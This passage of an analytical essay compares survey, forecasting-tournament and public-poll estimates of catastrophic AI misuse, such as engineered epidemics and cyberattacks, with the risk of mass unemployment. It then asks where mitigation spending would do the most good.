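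Financial losses reach the top level far more easily than deaths do. Its thresholds of $100 billion and a million deaths work out to $100,000 per death, compared with roughly $100 million under OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), Axios reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". This description omits financial losses, which may account for much of the one-in-five estimate. The top level also has no upper limit, so the experts gave a single probability for everything from a $100 billion theft to human extinction.

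### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, but for much deadlier events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

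The difference between 0.35% and 21% does not show that either group is wrong, because the tournament required 800 times as many deaths and did not count financial damage. Forecasts about epidemics are a closer comparison. Biosecurity experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years. If AI matched expert virologists, their estimate rose to 1.5% a year, or about 7% over five years. That is still only a third of 21%, even though the epidemic would need only a tenth as many deaths to count. The rest must come from cyberattacks, war and other weapons, or from a more pessimistic panel.

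The panel may well have been more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The tournament found a large gap of this kind. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. (Saeri and colleagues cite the 3% as the tournament's estimate, but it was the experts' alone.)

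On AI, though, the superforecasters have not earned much extra trust. The Institute later checked some of the tournament's short-term predictions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their low estimates of catastrophe may rest partly on the same mistake, although misjudging how fast AI improves doesn't mean they also misjudged how often people will use it to kill.

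In the tournament, the median superforecaster also gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered disease would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. The tournament had no comparable question about unemployment, which could count as a catastrophe under its definition only if it killed 800 million people. Tournaments provide evidence about how likely very deadly attacks are, but not about how such attacks rank against job loss.

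### What the public worries about

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that AI might cause, including cyberattacks and technological unemployment. Respondents rated how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it carefully. Surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy were the four highest-rated problems on both questions, ahead of unemployment.

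An international survey found a similar ranking. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues asked more than 17,000 people in 17 countries about the possible harms of AI. Cybersecurity was the most common worry, shared by 84% of respondents. More than two thirds were concerned about lost jobs and skills, and that worry was especially strong in India and South Africa.

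Neither result shows that the public fears an AI-enabled catastrophe more than mass unemployment. Respondents who worry about cybersecurity may be thinking of a stolen credit card number, and those who worry about lost jobs may be thinking of self-checkout machines at the supermarket. People can also say they are concerned about everything on a list. If 80% are concerned about attacks and 70% about jobs, at least half are concerned about both, and the poll doesn't show which they would choose to prevent.

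Many people still worry about jobs when the question specifies lasting harm. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. That is close to the fear of economy-wide job loss, though "too many" could mean almost any number. In the same poll, 77% worried that people would use AI to cause political chaos, which is a form of misuse but not a biological attack or a cyberattack.

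The public worries about jobs much more than AI experts do. In Pew Research Center surveys published in April 2025, 56% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss, compared with 25% of AI experts. About 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The experts may understand the technology better, but few of them are economists, their own skills are in demand, and they know less than a call-center worker does about how quickly her employer replaces people.

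These polls were all taken before 2026, so they came before Claude Mythos Preview drew attention to AI's hacking skills and before the hiring gap for young workers in exposed jobs widened to 19%. Either event could have changed how the two risks ranked.

Even an up-to-date poll would be weak evidence about how likely an engineered epidemic is, because most people have no way of judging that. It would be better evidence about how bad each outcome would be, since that depends partly on what people value. For example, pollsters could ask people whether they would rather face ten years without work or a 2% risk of death. Few surveys about AI include questions that specific.

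### Whether one fear crowds out the other

Critics often argue that debate about human extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some read about catastrophic danger, while others read about AI's present effects on society or its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

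People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Whichever headlines they saw, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. So a warning about an engineered virus probably doesn't make readers care less about unemployment.

The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines, which is a mild test compared with years of news coverage. They also measured worry, and a person can worry more about viruses without worrying less about jobs. But a legislative committee with ten days for hearings can't spend eight on biosecurity and eight on wage insurance. If attention to extinction crowds out attention to unemployment anywhere, it is more likely to do so in budgets and legislative calendars, which the experiments did not cover.

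### Where effort would help most

A reliable ranking of how grave the two risks are would not be enough to decide where to spend money, because the decision also depends on how much the spending would reduce each risk. Suppose an extra $1 billion would lower the chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.5 percentage points if spent on prevention, or the chance of catastrophic job loss by 0.1 points if spent on protecting workers. If the two catastrophes were equally harmful, the money should go to preventing attacks, even if job loss were three times as likely. It should go to protecting workers if catastrophic job loss would do six times as much harm.

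People in the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most useful ways to do good, often compare problems by how large they are, how far extra effort would reduce them (tractability), and how little others are already doing about them (neglectedness). Neglectedness matters because the first billion dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth.

The experts in the Delphi study seem to have thought that safeguards would work at least as well against attacks as against inequality and unemployment, and perhaps much better. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimated chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell by 9 percentage points, or 43%. Their estimate for inequality and unemployment fell by at most about 8 points, and possibly by much less. If that estimate started at 14%, it fell by 3 points, or 21%.

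Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may also have fallen furthest because safeguards are already under way, or because they started higher and had more room to fall. The experts were not asked which measures would work or what they would cost. Because of these gaps, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online chart of the results that ranks risks by how much mitigations reduce their expected severity, does not show where money would do the most good.

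The definition of the scenario may also have favored attacks. Screening DNA orders and filtering a model's answers are clearly "pragmatic" and "cost-effective", but replacing the wages of tens of millions of people may not be, since it could cost trillions of dollars a year. An expert who excluded anything that expensive would have seen few ways to lower the 11%, even though such payments might be the most effective remedy. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that specific budgets would sway the answers, and they accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

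Which risk to spend money on also depends on who is spending it. An AI developer and a finance ministry could agree about which risk is graver and still be right to work on different ones. The developer can do a lot about attacks by testing its models and restricting access to them, but it has few ways to protect jobs. One panellist compared AI developers to makers of solar cells, who are not responsible for finding work for coal miners. The panellist assigned that responsibility to mine owners, unions and governments. MIT similarly suggests that risks from the replacement of human labor may call for labor protections and competition policy, because safeguards on AI models will not be enough.

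It is hard to say which risk is more neglected. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. American unemployment benefits cost more than $30 billion a year. But these figures are not a fair comparison, because governments also spend billions of dollars on cybersecurity and epidemic preparation, and unemployment benefits are designed for people who will soon find another job. Almost no government has set aside money to support people who are permanently out of work.

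A grave risk that nobody knows how to reduce may still deserve a response. Saeri and colleagues mention responses such as limiting the use or development of the most advanced AI, or helping society adapt. One panellist compared cyberattacks to earthquakes. People in earthquake zones can't prevent earthquakes, so they put up stronger buildings and get better at rebuilding, and the panellist thought companies and governments should prepare for cyberattacks in the same way.
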